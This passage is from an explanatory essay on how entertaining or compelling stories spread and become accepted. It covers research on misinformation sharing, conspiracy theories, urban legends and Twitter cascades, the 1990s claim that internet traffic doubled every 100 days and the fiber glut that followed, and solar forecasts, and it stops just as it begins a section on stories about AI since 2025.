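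The same people rated their confidence in their estimates at 41.6 out of 100 after a false story and 37.6 after a false verdict, although their estimates were less accurate after the story. Confidence was also higher among people whose estimates were further from 50%, especially after stories. Part of this may be reasonable, because a person who correctly ignores the analyst knows nothing about the company and may well feel unsure of an answer of 50%, even though it is the best one available. But that does not explain why people who moved away from 50% on worthless information felt surer.

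Musolff and colleagues asked 2,000 people in two of the experiments whether they had used the irrelevant story. The 28% who said yes had moved by an average of 10.8 points and account for about four-fifths of the total effect. The researchers think these people noticed the story's influence but could not undo it. Some may instead have used the story on purpose, because they doubted the instructions or thought that a description of one company might be informative about another. Deliberate use cannot be the whole explanation, because about a third of participants in the main experiment had ignored the false verdict completely, and a false story still moved them by 2.1 points on average.

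Among the 72% who said they had not used the story, the average shift was 1.0 point, compared with 0.1 after a false verdict. That difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the evidence that stories influence people without their noticing is weak.

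## Do entertaining accounts spread further, and do people believe them?

People retell only some of the stories they remember. They choose partly by whether a story will hold a listener's attention, which a false story can do as well as a true one. They may also pass on a story without believing it.

### Does entertainment make a conspiracy theory believable?

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the work of people secretly plotting to do harm. In *The entertainment value of conspiracy theories*, Van Prooijen, Ligthart and colleagues (2021) propose that people enjoy such theories much as they enjoy detective novels, and that this enjoyment makes the theories easier to believe.

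In the first experiment, 300 British participants read an article about the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. One version said that somebody had started the fire deliberately and that the public had not learned the truth. The other said it was an accident. Both versions had the same word count and structure. Participants rated the conspiracy version more entertaining, with an average of 3.42 compared with 2.72 for the official version, on a five-point scale that combined ratings such as "exciting" and "dull". Belief in a plot averaged 2.84 after the conspiracy version and 1.72 after the official one.

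An article that argues for a conspiracy should increase belief in one even if it is boring. Van Prooijen and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the difference in belief was associated with the difference in how entertaining readers found the articles. That share was 0.19 of the 1.12-point difference, or about a sixth. When 301 Americans read about the death in jail of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, it was 0.26 of 0.54 points, or about half. Both shares may be too high, because people who already suspect a conspiracy are likely to find an article about it more gripping.

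A third experiment varied entertainment directly. In it, 500 Americans read about an election in an invented country, in either lively or bureaucratic language, with no mention of a conspiracy. Those who read the lively text rated claims such as that there would be cheating in the count as more likely (an average of 2.48 out of 5, compared with 2.01), though both averages were on the "unlikely" side of the scale. But the lively text described two furious candidates who were extremely close in the polls, while the dull one described candidates with "different viewpoints" and comparable support. A bitter and very close election is a reason to expect cheating, so the texts differed in evidence as well as in excitement.

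Van Prooijen and colleagues also found that people who crave intense experiences believed more conspiracy theories, but this trait explained only 9% of the variation in belief in one survey and 3% in another. A later study, *Evil perceptions but not entertainment value appraisals relate to conspiracy beliefs* (2024), did not replicate the finding that entertainment accounts for part of the effect on belief. Its results suggest that people believe in a plot more when they see the plotters as evil. The conspiracy versions were clearly more entertaining, but it is doubtful that this is why people believed them.

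### Interesting if true

Entertainment has a clearer effect on what people are willing to share. In three experiments by Altay, de Araujo and Mercier (2022), 904 people read a mix of true and false news items. They judged each item's accuracy, how interesting it would be if it turned out to be true, and their own chances of passing it on. Seeming accurate and seeming interesting if true each made people readier to share an item. The false news struck them as less accurate than the true news, but as more interesting if it were true. On balance, they still preferred to share the true news.

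A person can therefore pass on a doubtful claim without being fooled by it. People have reason to tell a neighbor about a 30% chance that a local reservoir is contaminated, but not about a 99% chance that it is fine. But when many people choose what to share in this way, the news in circulation becomes less accurate than the news as a whole. Suppose there are 900 ordinary claims, of which 90% are true, and 100 surprising ones, of which 30% are true, so that 84% of all the claims are true. If people share one in 30 of the ordinary claims and three in 10 of the surprising ones, 30 of each will circulate. Only 36 of these 60 claims, or 60%, are true, even though nobody in this example prefers falsehood or believes anything without good reason.

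In *That's Interesting!* (1971), the sociologist Murray Davis argues that an academic theory gets noticed when it denies something its audience takes for granted. Such a theory can be put in the form "what seems to be X is in reality non-X". One of his examples is Émile Durkheim's claim that suicide, which looks like an individual act, is a process characteristic of a society.

Audiences find a theory obvious if it confirms one of their assumptions, irrelevant if it has nothing to do with their assumptions, and absurd if it denies all of them. Whether a theory is interesting therefore depends on the audience. Experts have often already rejected what the public assumes, so a claim that fascinates the public may be familiar to experts, and one that fascinates experts may seem like common sense to the public.

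Davis considers truth nearly irrelevant to a theory's impact. His evidence is limited because he looked for what widely circulated theories had in common, without checking how many forgotten theories also denied an assumption. If he is right that denying a common assumption helps a theory spread, this works against accuracy when the assumption is well founded, because a theory that denies it starts out less probable. The same effect helps to correct assumptions that are mere habits of thought.

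### Disgusting legends

A story can spread even if listeners don't enjoy it. In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) studied urban legends, which people tell as true. They proposed that these legends survive partly by arousing an emotion that most people share. They call this emotional selection, and they tested it with disgust because people seem unlikely to want to pass disgust on.

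Heath and colleagues had 63 students rate 112 legends, and the students were more willing to pass on those they found interesting, surprising or plausible. They were also more willing to pass on disgusting legends, but this effect appeared only after the researchers controlled for how plausible and informative each legend was. A second study varied how disgusting the legends were. In the middle version of one, a man drinks a soda and finds a dead rat at the bottom. In the mildest version he notices the smell and drinks nothing, and in the strongest he swallows pieces of the rat. Each of 42 students read 12 legends at a single level of disgust. On a seven-point scale, willingness to pass the legends on was 0.71 points higher for the strongest versions than for the mildest, but barely higher for the middle versions. Students found the strongest versions the least plausible.

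The students were only saying what they would do, so Heath and colleagues also counted how many of ten websites listed each of 76 legends. Each additional disgusting element, such as contact with rats or eating something that isn't food, raised a legend's chance of appearing on one more site by about 20%. This measure is closer to real behavior, though the people who ran the sites collected legends as a hobby and may have particularly liked disgusting ones.

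Plausibility still mattered in both rating studies. A story's success depends on several qualities, and a strong enough emotion can make up for lower plausibility.

### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known evidence that falsehood spreads faster than truth comes from Twitter. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, collected claims that six fact-checking organizations had judged true, false or mixed, and traced how they spread between 2006 and 2017. The data contain about 126,000 cascades, involving 3 million people. A cascade is one original tweet with all its retweets, so a rumor that ten people post independently has ten cascades.

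False cascades were larger, spread faster and passed through longer chains of retweets. True ones rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false ones reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. These results held after the researchers removed bots. The users who spread false news had fewer followers, so influential users did not explain its reach. After allowing for such differences between users, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted.

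Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that novelty was the cause. For about 5,000 users, they compared the topics of each rumor with those of tweets the user had been exposed to in the previous 60 days, and the false rumors differed more than the true ones. Replies to false rumors also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, joy and trust. This fits the experiments on interest and disgust, but the researchers say they cannot claim that novelty caused the retweets.

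Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalyzed these results in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. When they compared true and false cascades that had reached the same number of people, the differences in shape disappeared. Ugander told Stanford Engineering in *How do you beat fake news* that a story that reaches many people has to spread broadly, deeply or both. False news went deeper because its cascades were bigger, and no special kind of person-to-person spread is needed to explain it. People still pass false news on more readily, which Juul and Ugander call infectiousness.

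A moderate difference in how often people retweet something can produce a large difference in the size of the cascade. If each tweet leads to an average of 0.5 retweets, each of those to another 0.5, and so on, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 tweets. If each tweet leads to 70% more retweets, an average of 0.85, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − 0.85) ≈ 6.7 tweets, more than three times as many.

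Some difference between true and false rumors may remain after the matching. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) analyzes individual retweets and reports that false rumors still attracted more of them after allowing for the cascade's total size, especially further down the chain. Claims about chains are uncertain, however, because Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster and researchers have to infer who got the story from whom. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade.

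The sample also limits the conclusion. Fact-checkers investigate claims that somebody doubts, so the "true news" in the study leaves out most ordinary reporting. Vosoughi and colleagues had students check 13,240 further cascades that no fact-checker had covered and found the same pattern, but those were rumors too. A story can also reach many people through many small cascades. In the Twitter data, true rumors were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate cascades. If 2,000 people post a true story independently and each post gets five retweets, the story gets 10,000 retweets even though every cascade is small. Vosoughi and colleagues mention an earlier study of about 4,000 rumors on Facebook in which true rumors received more shares per rumor than false ones, but they discount it because it was smaller and ended before false news became common.

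Later work does not show that false stories always spread further. *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity* (Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger, 2025) examined about 2 million tweets on 123 stories and linked a story's reappearance to both its ambiguity and whether it was false. Holistic News describes four experiments in which researchers at two Australian universities created persuasive messages from either true or false information. People found the true messages more interesting and were more willing to share them.

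That result need not contradict the Twitter study. The Australian researchers wrote their falsehoods for the experiment, whereas fact-checkers noticed a false rumor on Twitter only after people had found it worth repeating. Most invented claims may well be dull, and dull claims disappear before anyone checks them. True stories face less of this selection, since news organizations report many events simply because they happened.

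### Stories as epidemics

The economist Robert Shiller, in a 2017 lecture and the book *Narrative Economics* (2019), argues that popular stories spread like diseases and affect spending, investment and recessions. One of his examples is the Laffer curve, the idea that cutting high tax rates can raise revenue. It became famous along with a story that Arthur Laffer had drawn it on a napkin in a Washington restaurant. Shiller thinks the napkin helped the idea spread.

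He borrows a standard model of epidemics that divides the population into people who have not yet caught the story ($S$), people who are spreading it ($I$) and people who have lost interest ($R$), each as a share of the total:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -cSI \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = cSI - rI \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = rI$$

The catching rate $c$ is the number of people a spreader would win over per day if nobody else had heard the story. The rate of losing interest $r$ is the share of spreaders who stop each day, so the average spreader spreads it for $1/r$ days. At the start, each spreader therefore recruits $c/r$ others, and the story dies out if that number is below one.

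If it is above one, the share $z$ of people who eventually catch the story satisfies

$$z = 1 - e^{-(c/r)z}$$

By the end, a share $z$ of the population has told the story to $c/r$ people each, so the average person has been told $(c/r)z$ times. If people choose their listeners at random, the chance that a person was never told is $e^{-(c/r)z}$. When each spreader recruits 5 others early on, the average person is told almost five times, and about 99% of people hear the story. When each recruits 1.5, the average person is told 0.87 times, and about 58% hear it. In both cases the story fades without anyone refuting it, because spreaders run out of new listeners.

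In the model, a slight improvement in a story can decide whether it becomes widely known. Staying interesting for longer helps as much as being catchier, because final reach depends only on the ratio of the two rates. But the model is poor at predicting how far a particular story will go, because stories that spread equally fast at first can have very different final reach. Suppose each spreader of one story initially wins over 0.5 people a day and keeps at it for 10 days, while each spreader of another wins over 1.2 people a day but tires of it after 1.25 days. In both cases the number of spreaders at first grows at a rate of 0.4 per day ($c - r$), but the first story has a ratio of 5 and reaches 99% of people, while the second has a ratio of 1.5 and reaches 58%.

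A more basic objection is that fitting the curve does not show why the story spread. Mentions of a hurricane also rise and fall, because the hurricane arrives and leaves. With two adjustable rates, the model can match many such humps, whether people are passing on a story, reacting separately to the same event or watching the same broadcast. The catching rate only quantifies the story's appeal. To explain that appeal, researchers need experiments like the one with the rat, in which they change the story and see whether people treat it differently.

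In *The Macroeconomics of Narratives*, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry used software to measure the narratives in American companies' annual reports and earnings calls, then tracked which companies adopted them. A company was more likely to become optimistic after other companies had, particularly in its own industry. Companies expanded after turning optimistic, although their optimism did not predict better underlying performance. Using these estimates in a model of the whole economy, they attributed 19% of the variation in output to narratives, along with 32% of the fall in output during the early 2000s recession and 18% of the fall during the Great Recession.

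Companies might turn optimistic together because they have all seen the same good news, without influencing one another. The finding on performance is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, since real good news should have shown up in later results, but the shared news could have been misleading. The percentages also depend on the rest of the economic model. Because the optimism is mostly a matter of tone, the study is better evidence that moods spread among companies than that particular stories do.

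### Sharing without believing

The epidemic model treats hearing a story, believing it and repeating it as a single move from $S$ to $I$, but in life these are separate events. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, showed about 1,000 Americans a set of political headlines. Participants asked about sharing would consider sharing 37% of the false headlines that suited their own party, while those asked about accuracy rated only 18% of such headlines accurate. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues that people spread striking news for the same social reasons that they gossip, and that we therefore can't infer anything about what they believe from how readily a story spreads.

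The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who worked on the "interesting if true" experiments, extends this argument to belief itself. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much less gullible than their talk suggests, because many of the beliefs they profess have little connection to what they do. During the 2016 American election, a rumor accused Hillary Clinton's associates of abusing children in the basement of a Washington pizzeria, and many people told pollsters they believed it. Anyone who really thought children were imprisoned there would surely do something drastic. One man did go there with a rifle, while others left the restaurant a one-star review. Mercier concludes that most people who said they believed the rumor were expressing hostility toward Clinton more than an ordinary belief about what was in the basement.

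This is a strong objection to using shares, or even survey answers, to measure how many people a story has persuaded. It applies to much of the evidence on entertaining accounts, including the experiments on conspiracy theories, where agreeing with an item had no consequences for participants. Exposure can also be lower than the largest cascades suggest. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* cites an estimate that the average American adult was shown a little more than one false item during the 2016 election.

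But people do act on some false stories. Heath and colleagues describe a legend that gang members drove at night without headlights and killed the first driver who flashed at them. The legend discouraged drivers in many American cities from flashing their headlights as a courtesy. In a 1985 poll, 60% of parents worried that strangers might have tampered with their children's Halloween candy, but when the sociologist Joel Best examined every reported incident since 1958, he found a few minor cuts and many hoaxes. A false tweet that Barack Obama had been injured in an explosion briefly wiped $130 billion off the stock market, according to Vosoughi and colleagues.

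What people stand to lose by acting may explain much of the difference. A driver who doesn't flash their headlights loses nothing if the legend is false and might be saved if it is true, so a small suspicion is enough. Storming a pizzeria is dangerous and criminal, so it would take near certainty. Traders had to decide within seconds and could reverse their decisions minutes later. If this is right, sharing a story is an especially poor predictor of acting on it when people have a lot to lose, and entertaining falsehoods do most of their damage through easy precautions, small purchases and votes. Rumors can also push people toward something they already half want to do. In the Detroit riots of 1943, white and Black residents spread nearly identical stories, each accusing the other side of throwing a baby from a bridge.

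People who share a rumor without believing it can still lead others to believe it. Someone who forwards it as a joke does not control how the next reader takes it, and van Prooijen and colleagues cite evidence that people judge statements as truer after seeing them repeatedly.

### Famous experts and accurate ones

Audiences also choose among the people who offer explanations. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock compared the fame of 284 experts with the accuracy of their political and economic forecasts. Those the media sought out most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues and tended to make worse forecasts.

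Tetlock connects this with the difference between foxes and the less accurate hedgehogs, his name for experts with one big idea. A hedgehog can give an interviewer a clear story with a confident ending, while a fox is likely to add several qualifications. If two experts both have reason to think a government is 70% likely to fall, one might say 70% and the other might say that it will certainly fall. The second expert makes the better guest but is less accurate. Over many such cases, the average squared error is 0.21 for the first expert and 0.30 for the second, although they know the same things.

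The correlation does not show that producers select for bad forecasts. Fame may make experts bolder, since a person known for a big idea has reason to keep applying it. Tetlock thinks that experts, the media and the public all contribute to the pattern. He did not measure how entertaining the experts were, so the link with entertainment is an inference from their style. Audiences that never see a tally of past forecasts have little besides style to judge experts by.

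## How does a story become the accepted view of a new technology?

A new technology has no track record, so people have to decide whether to invest in it, work on it or regulate it before anyone knows what it will do. Most of them may share a view of it before good measurements exist. An account, whether true or false, can become the consensus because data are missing, checking is expensive, a promising account attracts money and talent, and people profit from telling it.

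### Claims before measurements

Early on, the main evidence about a technology is often a demonstration and fast growth from a tiny base. Neither shows much about how widely the technology will eventually be used. A product that will reach every home and one that will appeal only to hobbyists can both grow tenfold in their first year. Similarly, two stories in the epidemic model can spread equally fast at first but differ greatly in final reach.

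Statistics about a new technology take longer to produce than stories, because somebody has to decide what to count and get companies to report it. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, published by the U.S. Department of Commerce in April 1998, acknowledged that reliable economy-wide figures on the internet were hard to find and used examples from companies and industries instead. One was Amazon, whose sales had risen from less than $16 million to $148 million in a year. The example is true, but a report built on such examples was unlikely to include a bookseller whose website sold almost nothing.

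### Copying instead of checking

When a claim is hard to check, it makes sense to look at what other people have decided. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how this can lead a whole group of reasonable people to make the same mistake. In an information cascade (as distinct from a cascade of retweets), people ignore their own evidence because earlier decisions seem to outweigh it.

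Suppose a technology is equally likely to succeed or fail, and each investor who looks into it reaches the right conclusion two-thirds of the time. Investors decide one after another, and they see what earlier investors did but not what those investors found. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they go with their own finding.

The first investor follows her own finding. The second follows his own too, even if it disagrees with hers, because the evidence is then balanced. Their decisions therefore reveal what each of them found. If both invest, the third investor can infer that both findings were favorable. Even if his own is unfavorable, the count is two to one, so he invests regardless of what he found. The fourth investor learns nothing from his decision, so she is in the same position as he was, as is everyone after her.

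In nine such pairs, on average, the first two investors are both right four times, both wrong once, and split four times. A split cancels out, and the process starts again with the next pair. When a herd forms, the chance that it is wrong is therefore

$$\frac{\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2}{\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2} = \frac{1}{5}$$

That is better than the one in three for an investor working alone, but far worse than the group could do by sharing its findings. If 101 investors pooled their findings and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. The herd does worse because only two findings support its choice, even if it has a thousand members.

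The share of herds that are wrong depends on how people break ties. In the 1992 model they toss a coin, so the second investor sometimes copies the first despite his own contrary finding. Their agreement is then weaker evidence, and two herds in seven are wrong. The one-in-five figure comes from *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of three decades of this research.

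Such a herd is easy to break up, however long it has lasted. If a public report as reliable as one investor's finding contradicts the herd, the lead of favorable findings over unfavorable ones falls from two to one. The next investor with an unfavorable finding then faces a tie and follows her own finding, so people start using their own evidence again. Herds also depend on people having few options. An investor who can invest any amount reveals roughly how confident she is, and Bikhchandani and colleagues show that later investors can then often work out the truth.

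In laboratory experiments, people seem to copy others too little. Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* pooled 13 experiments based on the model. When participants would have done better to follow others against their own information, they earned only 53% of the possible payoffs. According to an extract in Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others*, the average participant abandoned their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above two to one. The third investor in the example faces odds of exactly two to one, so he would be on the borderline. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, argue that Weizsäcker's method can classify rational choices as irrational.

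Every participant in these experiments receives a private signal. Most people have no evidence of their own about a new technology, so nothing holds them back from copying others. The model is probably better at describing how a consensus can rest on very little evidence than how people treat evidence they have gathered themselves.

### Expectations that help make themselves true

The future of a technology depends partly on what people expect of it, unlike the fixed fact that investors in the cascade model are trying to guess. The sociologist Harro van Lente described in the 1990s how a promise about a technology can turn into a requirement. Once researchers and funders accept that something is possible, they set targets for it, and anyone who falls behind has to explain why.

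Moore's law is a standard example. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly and predicted that this would continue. Chipmakers came to plan around the prediction because each expected its rivals to keep pace. Their spending on research helped keep the prediction true, although it could not have done so if continued doubling had been physically impossible.

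Borup and colleagues brought this work together in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). They argue that expectations not only describe the future but also attract resources, coordinate people who have never met and give them roles to fill. They also discuss how scientists who work on a technology often have more doubts about it than people at some distance from the laboratory, who see the results without the difficulties.

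Under radical uncertainty, nobody can calculate what a new technology will earn, so investors imagine a future in some detail and act as if it were going to happen. The sociologist Jens Beckert, in *Imagined Futures* (2016), calls these beliefs "fictional expectations", though he does not mean that they are false.

Expectations can change how much people invest in a technology, how many of them use it and how cheaply companies can make it, but they cannot change whether a blood test works. Investors valued the American company Theranos at about $9 billion in 2014 because they believed it could run many tests on a few drops of blood, but the tests were unreliable.

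### Who gains from a strong account

Founders need money and staff before they have a product to sell, and they attract more of both by saying the technology will change everything than by saying it might work. Investors who already own shares gain when the story makes others want to buy them. Journalists and analysts gain readers and clients from bold claims, for the same reasons that confident experts make better guests than careful ones.

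People can become too confident in a new technology without anyone lying to them. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 5% chance of returning 50 times the money and will otherwise return nothing. The average return is 2.5 times the money, so investing is a good decision even though the company has a 95% chance of failing. Onlookers who see that a respected investor has put in $20 million, but don't know the investor's estimate, may take the investment as a sign that the company will probably succeed.

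### "Doubling every 100 days"

In the late 1990s, people in government, finance and the press widely believed that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would grow about 12.5-fold each year ($2^{365/100}$). Researchers who looked for evidence found that traffic was roughly doubling each year.

The claim had once been about right. Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation funded the main American backbone network and published good statistics, which showed traffic doubling each year. Private carriers then took over and kept their data private. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, estimated that traffic grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, or doubled every 110 days. Growth slowed to about 100% a year in 1997, but the slowdown was hard to see because the public statistics had ended just before the boom.

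Much of the story that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days came from UUNet, a large backbone carrier owned by the telephone company WorldCom. A later industry report, described by Laser Focus World, traced it to a WorldCom press release of February 1997. The software company Inktomi repeated the figure in a white paper that year, crediting UUNet's Mike O'Dell, and the Commerce Department relied on Inktomi. The department's report presents the doubling as UUNet's estimate on page 8 but as fact on page 2. The Associated Press then repeated the claim to its readers, adding "the government said". A month later, a columnist in The Newtown Bee's *Internet Info for Real People* (1998) remarked that this was the line that had stuck.

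One company's claim had become an official statistic in little more than a year, and its meaning had changed. In a 2010 message to a mailing list of network engineers, Odlyzko wrote that from 1997 O'Dell and UUNet's chief executive, John Sidgmore, had talked mostly about capacity rather than traffic, and only about UUNet. The press and public took them to mean all traffic on the internet. At one conference, a questioner asked Sidgmore about traffic, he answered about capacity, and neither seemed to notice the difference.

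For years, others kept repeating the claim that data traffic was doubling every few months. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. In late 2000, James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and offered this as proof that fiber supply could not meet demand for several years.

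### What people could have known

Coffman and Odlyzko estimated internet traffic from incomplete public data, such as the published traffic at the points where carriers exchanged data, which had grown by about 100% a year since late 1996. As a check, they took the roughly 20 million American home accounts, each online for about 25 hours a month and downloading about 5,000 bits a second, which comes to around 1,000 terabytes a month. They reckoned that total traffic must be at least twice that, since offices had more computers than homes. They acknowledged a large margin of error, but even a very rough estimate can be enough to distinguish traffic that doubles each year from traffic that grows 12.5-fold.

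Simple arithmetic was enough to show that internet traffic had not doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of almost 17 million. Odlyzko calculated that even 500 million users would each have needed to move about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most users had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day. By then, several consulting firms had also published much lower growth rates, mostly close to a doubling each year.

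Many insiders knew the claim was false. When Odlyzko asked network engineers in 2010 what they had thought at the time, those who had worked at large carriers since the early 1990s said they had been sure of this by the end of the decade. People who had joined later, especially at small providers, had tended to believe the claim. One remembered a business whose traffic grew 1,000-fold in two years. They had seen real growth, but at small companies that started with almost no traffic.

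The engineers who knew that internet traffic was not growing tenfold each year had kept quiet, some out of loyalty to a small profession and others because expansion plans get little scrutiny when demand appears to be exploding. Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T, met the managers of its internet business in late 2000 and found that they had been repeating the tenfold figure to customers. He persuaded them that traffic was only about doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so it was gaining on its rivals, yet many at the meeting seemed disappointed, because the belief that they were losing ground had helped them argue for a bigger budget.

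These are memories from a decade later, and people readily recall having doubted something that turned out to be false. The published estimates are firmer evidence, and they also show a weakness in the cascade model, in which one credible public report is enough to stop people copying each other. Coffman and Odlyzko published such a report in October 1998, yet the claim survived for at least two more years. Incentives and many people's unawareness of the report explain this better than copying does.

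### What was built on the claim?

Dreazen reports in the Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* that the belief led more than a dozen companies to build networks. Gerena reports that so many of them were digging up the streets in Washington, D.C., that the mayor imposed a moratorium.

Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, estimates that American long-distance fiber grew about 5-fold in miles between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Each fiber could also carry about 100 times as much, because engineers had learned to send many colors of light down it at once. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about 4-fold. Part of the mistake was to apply the internet's supposed growth to the whole network, of which it was then a small part. Odlyzko's figures for 1997 reproduce the 4-fold growth:

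| Type of traffic | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private data networks | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Public internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

If the internet had grown by a factor of 12.5 each year, the total would have increased about 2,400-fold and even the new fiber would have been far too little, so anyone who believed the claim had good reason to lay fiber.

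Hecht reports in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that a speaker at an industry forum in March 2001 estimated the dubious loans for laying fiber at about $250 billion. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12 billion in debt. WorldCom went bankrupt that summer, partly because of accounting fraud.

It is less clear how much of this the story caused. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, attribute the boom to changes in technology and regulation, which made forecasts very uncertain. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates the fiber that companies owned from the fiber they swapped and leased, and concludes that the physical construction was not excessive. Odlyzko's own figures partly support this. Fiber miles grew 5-fold and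 demand 4-fold, so most of the glut came from the 100-fold improvement in what each fiber could carry. But that improvement was known at the time, and a company that expected demand to double each year should have allowed for it.

The new capacity didn't create the traffic to fill it, either. For example, when the Swiss university network tripled the capacity of its overloaded link to the United States in December 1998, traffic rose briefly and then went back to its usual growth of about 88% a year. Investors had funded the new capacity because they expected traffic to grow 12-fold each year, but users' demand didn't grow that fast.

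### When the sober forecasts were too low

For a long time, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, underestimated how fast solar power would grow. A 2015 study by Matthieu Metayer, Christian Breyer and Hans-Josef Fell compared the agency's annual scenarios for the world's energy supply with what happened. The agency's main scenario in 2010 had about 180 gigawatts of solar panels installed worldwide by 2024. The world reached that level around the start of 2015, and by the end of 2024 it had more than 1,800 gigawatts, about ten times the projected figure. From the roughly 40 gigawatts installed in 2010, the projection implied growth of 11% a year, but actual growth was over 31%.

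Academic models did no better on costs. Way and colleagues, in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, that reduced costs by four-fifths, while the average projection implied a drop of less than a quarter.

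The agency replies that its scenarios are not forecasts, because they describe what would follow from particular government policies. That is a fair account of the method, but governments and companies used the scenarios to plan, and the errors went in the same direction year after year. When the Meister Consultants Group compared old projections in 2015, the most accurate came from Greenpeace, a campaigning organization with an obvious interest in optimistic projections.

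Expectations helped make the hopeful account true. Germany and other countries paid generous prices for solar electricity, so manufacturers built more factories and learned to make panels more cheaply. The cost of panels has fallen roughly 20% each time total production has doubled. Cheaper panels then attracted more buyers, creating feedback that the extra fiber did not produce.

The official solar projections were dull and detailed but not fully careful, because they gave too little weight to a long record of falling costs. Simply extending past trends would have worked better for both internet traffic and solar panels. It would have predicted that traffic would double each year, as it had in the early 1990s, and that the cost of panels would fall steeply. But trends are not a safe guide in general, since people who extended the traffic trend of 1995 and 1996 were badly wrong.

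### Is there a general pattern?

Many people think expectations of new technologies follow a common pattern. The best-known version is the "hype cycle", which Jackie Fenn of the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. In this model, expectations rise quickly to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for.

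Dedehayir and Steinert reviewed the research on the hype cycle in *The hype cycle model* (2016) and found mixed support. Some technologies show a peak and a trough, but others do not. Researchers also measure expectations in different ways, such as by counting news articles or internet searches. Gartner itself has labeled the vertical axis "visibility" in some years and "expectations" in others, although a scandal can raise a technology's visibility while lowering expectations for it. The curve also has no fixed time scale, so people can always say that a technology that has not recovered is still in the trough.

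Gartner's own charts allow a rough test of its hype cycle. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed the charts published from 2000 to 2016 and counted more than 200 technologies. Over 50 appeared in only one year's chart, and only a handful followed the whole curve even roughly as expected. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough of disillusionment never come out.

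Compelling stories can seem more closely linked to financial bubbles than they are, because people remember the cases that fit. Suppose that 20 of 100 new technologies lead to a bubble, and that 18 of those 20 had a compelling story behind them. A historian who studies only bubbles will find such a story in 90% of them. But if 60 of the other 80 technologies also had a compelling story, then only 18 of the 78 technologies with one, or 23%, led to a bubble. Knowing that a technology has a compelling story therefore raises the estimated chance of a bubble only from 20% to 23%.

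Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch avoided this problem in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) by comparing 58 major technologies, including many that never produced a bubble. They conclude that bubbles are more likely when nobody knows how a technology will make money, when investors can buy shares in companies that depend on it alone, when inexperienced investors enter the market, and when a strong narrative leads many people to expect the same future. Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic gave the public such a narrative, and shares in aircraft companies soared.

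Goldfarb and Kirsch's study of 58 cases is the best evidence of a general pattern, in which narratives are one cause among several. Without suitable shares to buy, or newcomers to buy them, even a very popular story may not move prices much. But 58 cases are few for separating four causes that often occur together, and Goldfarb and Kirsch had to judge the strength of each narrative knowing how the case had ended. A bubble also shows only that investors paid too much, and the technology may still succeed. Aircraft shares crashed after 1929, but flying replaced the ocean liner within a few decades.

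## How have stories shaped beliefs about AI since 2025?

Investors have put enormous sums into AI while people still disagree about what it will do, which has left plenty of room for stories about it. Some of the most influential stories have been alarming and others dismissive. Many included dates and figures, so we can check what they were based on and, in a few cases, how accurate they have been so far.

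### A memo from June 2028

The story that most visibly affected markets was *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay that Citrini Research published online on Sunday, 22 February. Citrini, a small firm that James van Geelen founded in 2023, wrote the leading finance newsletter on Substack. It labeled the essay "a scenario, not a prediction" and said it wanted to explore a neglected risk.

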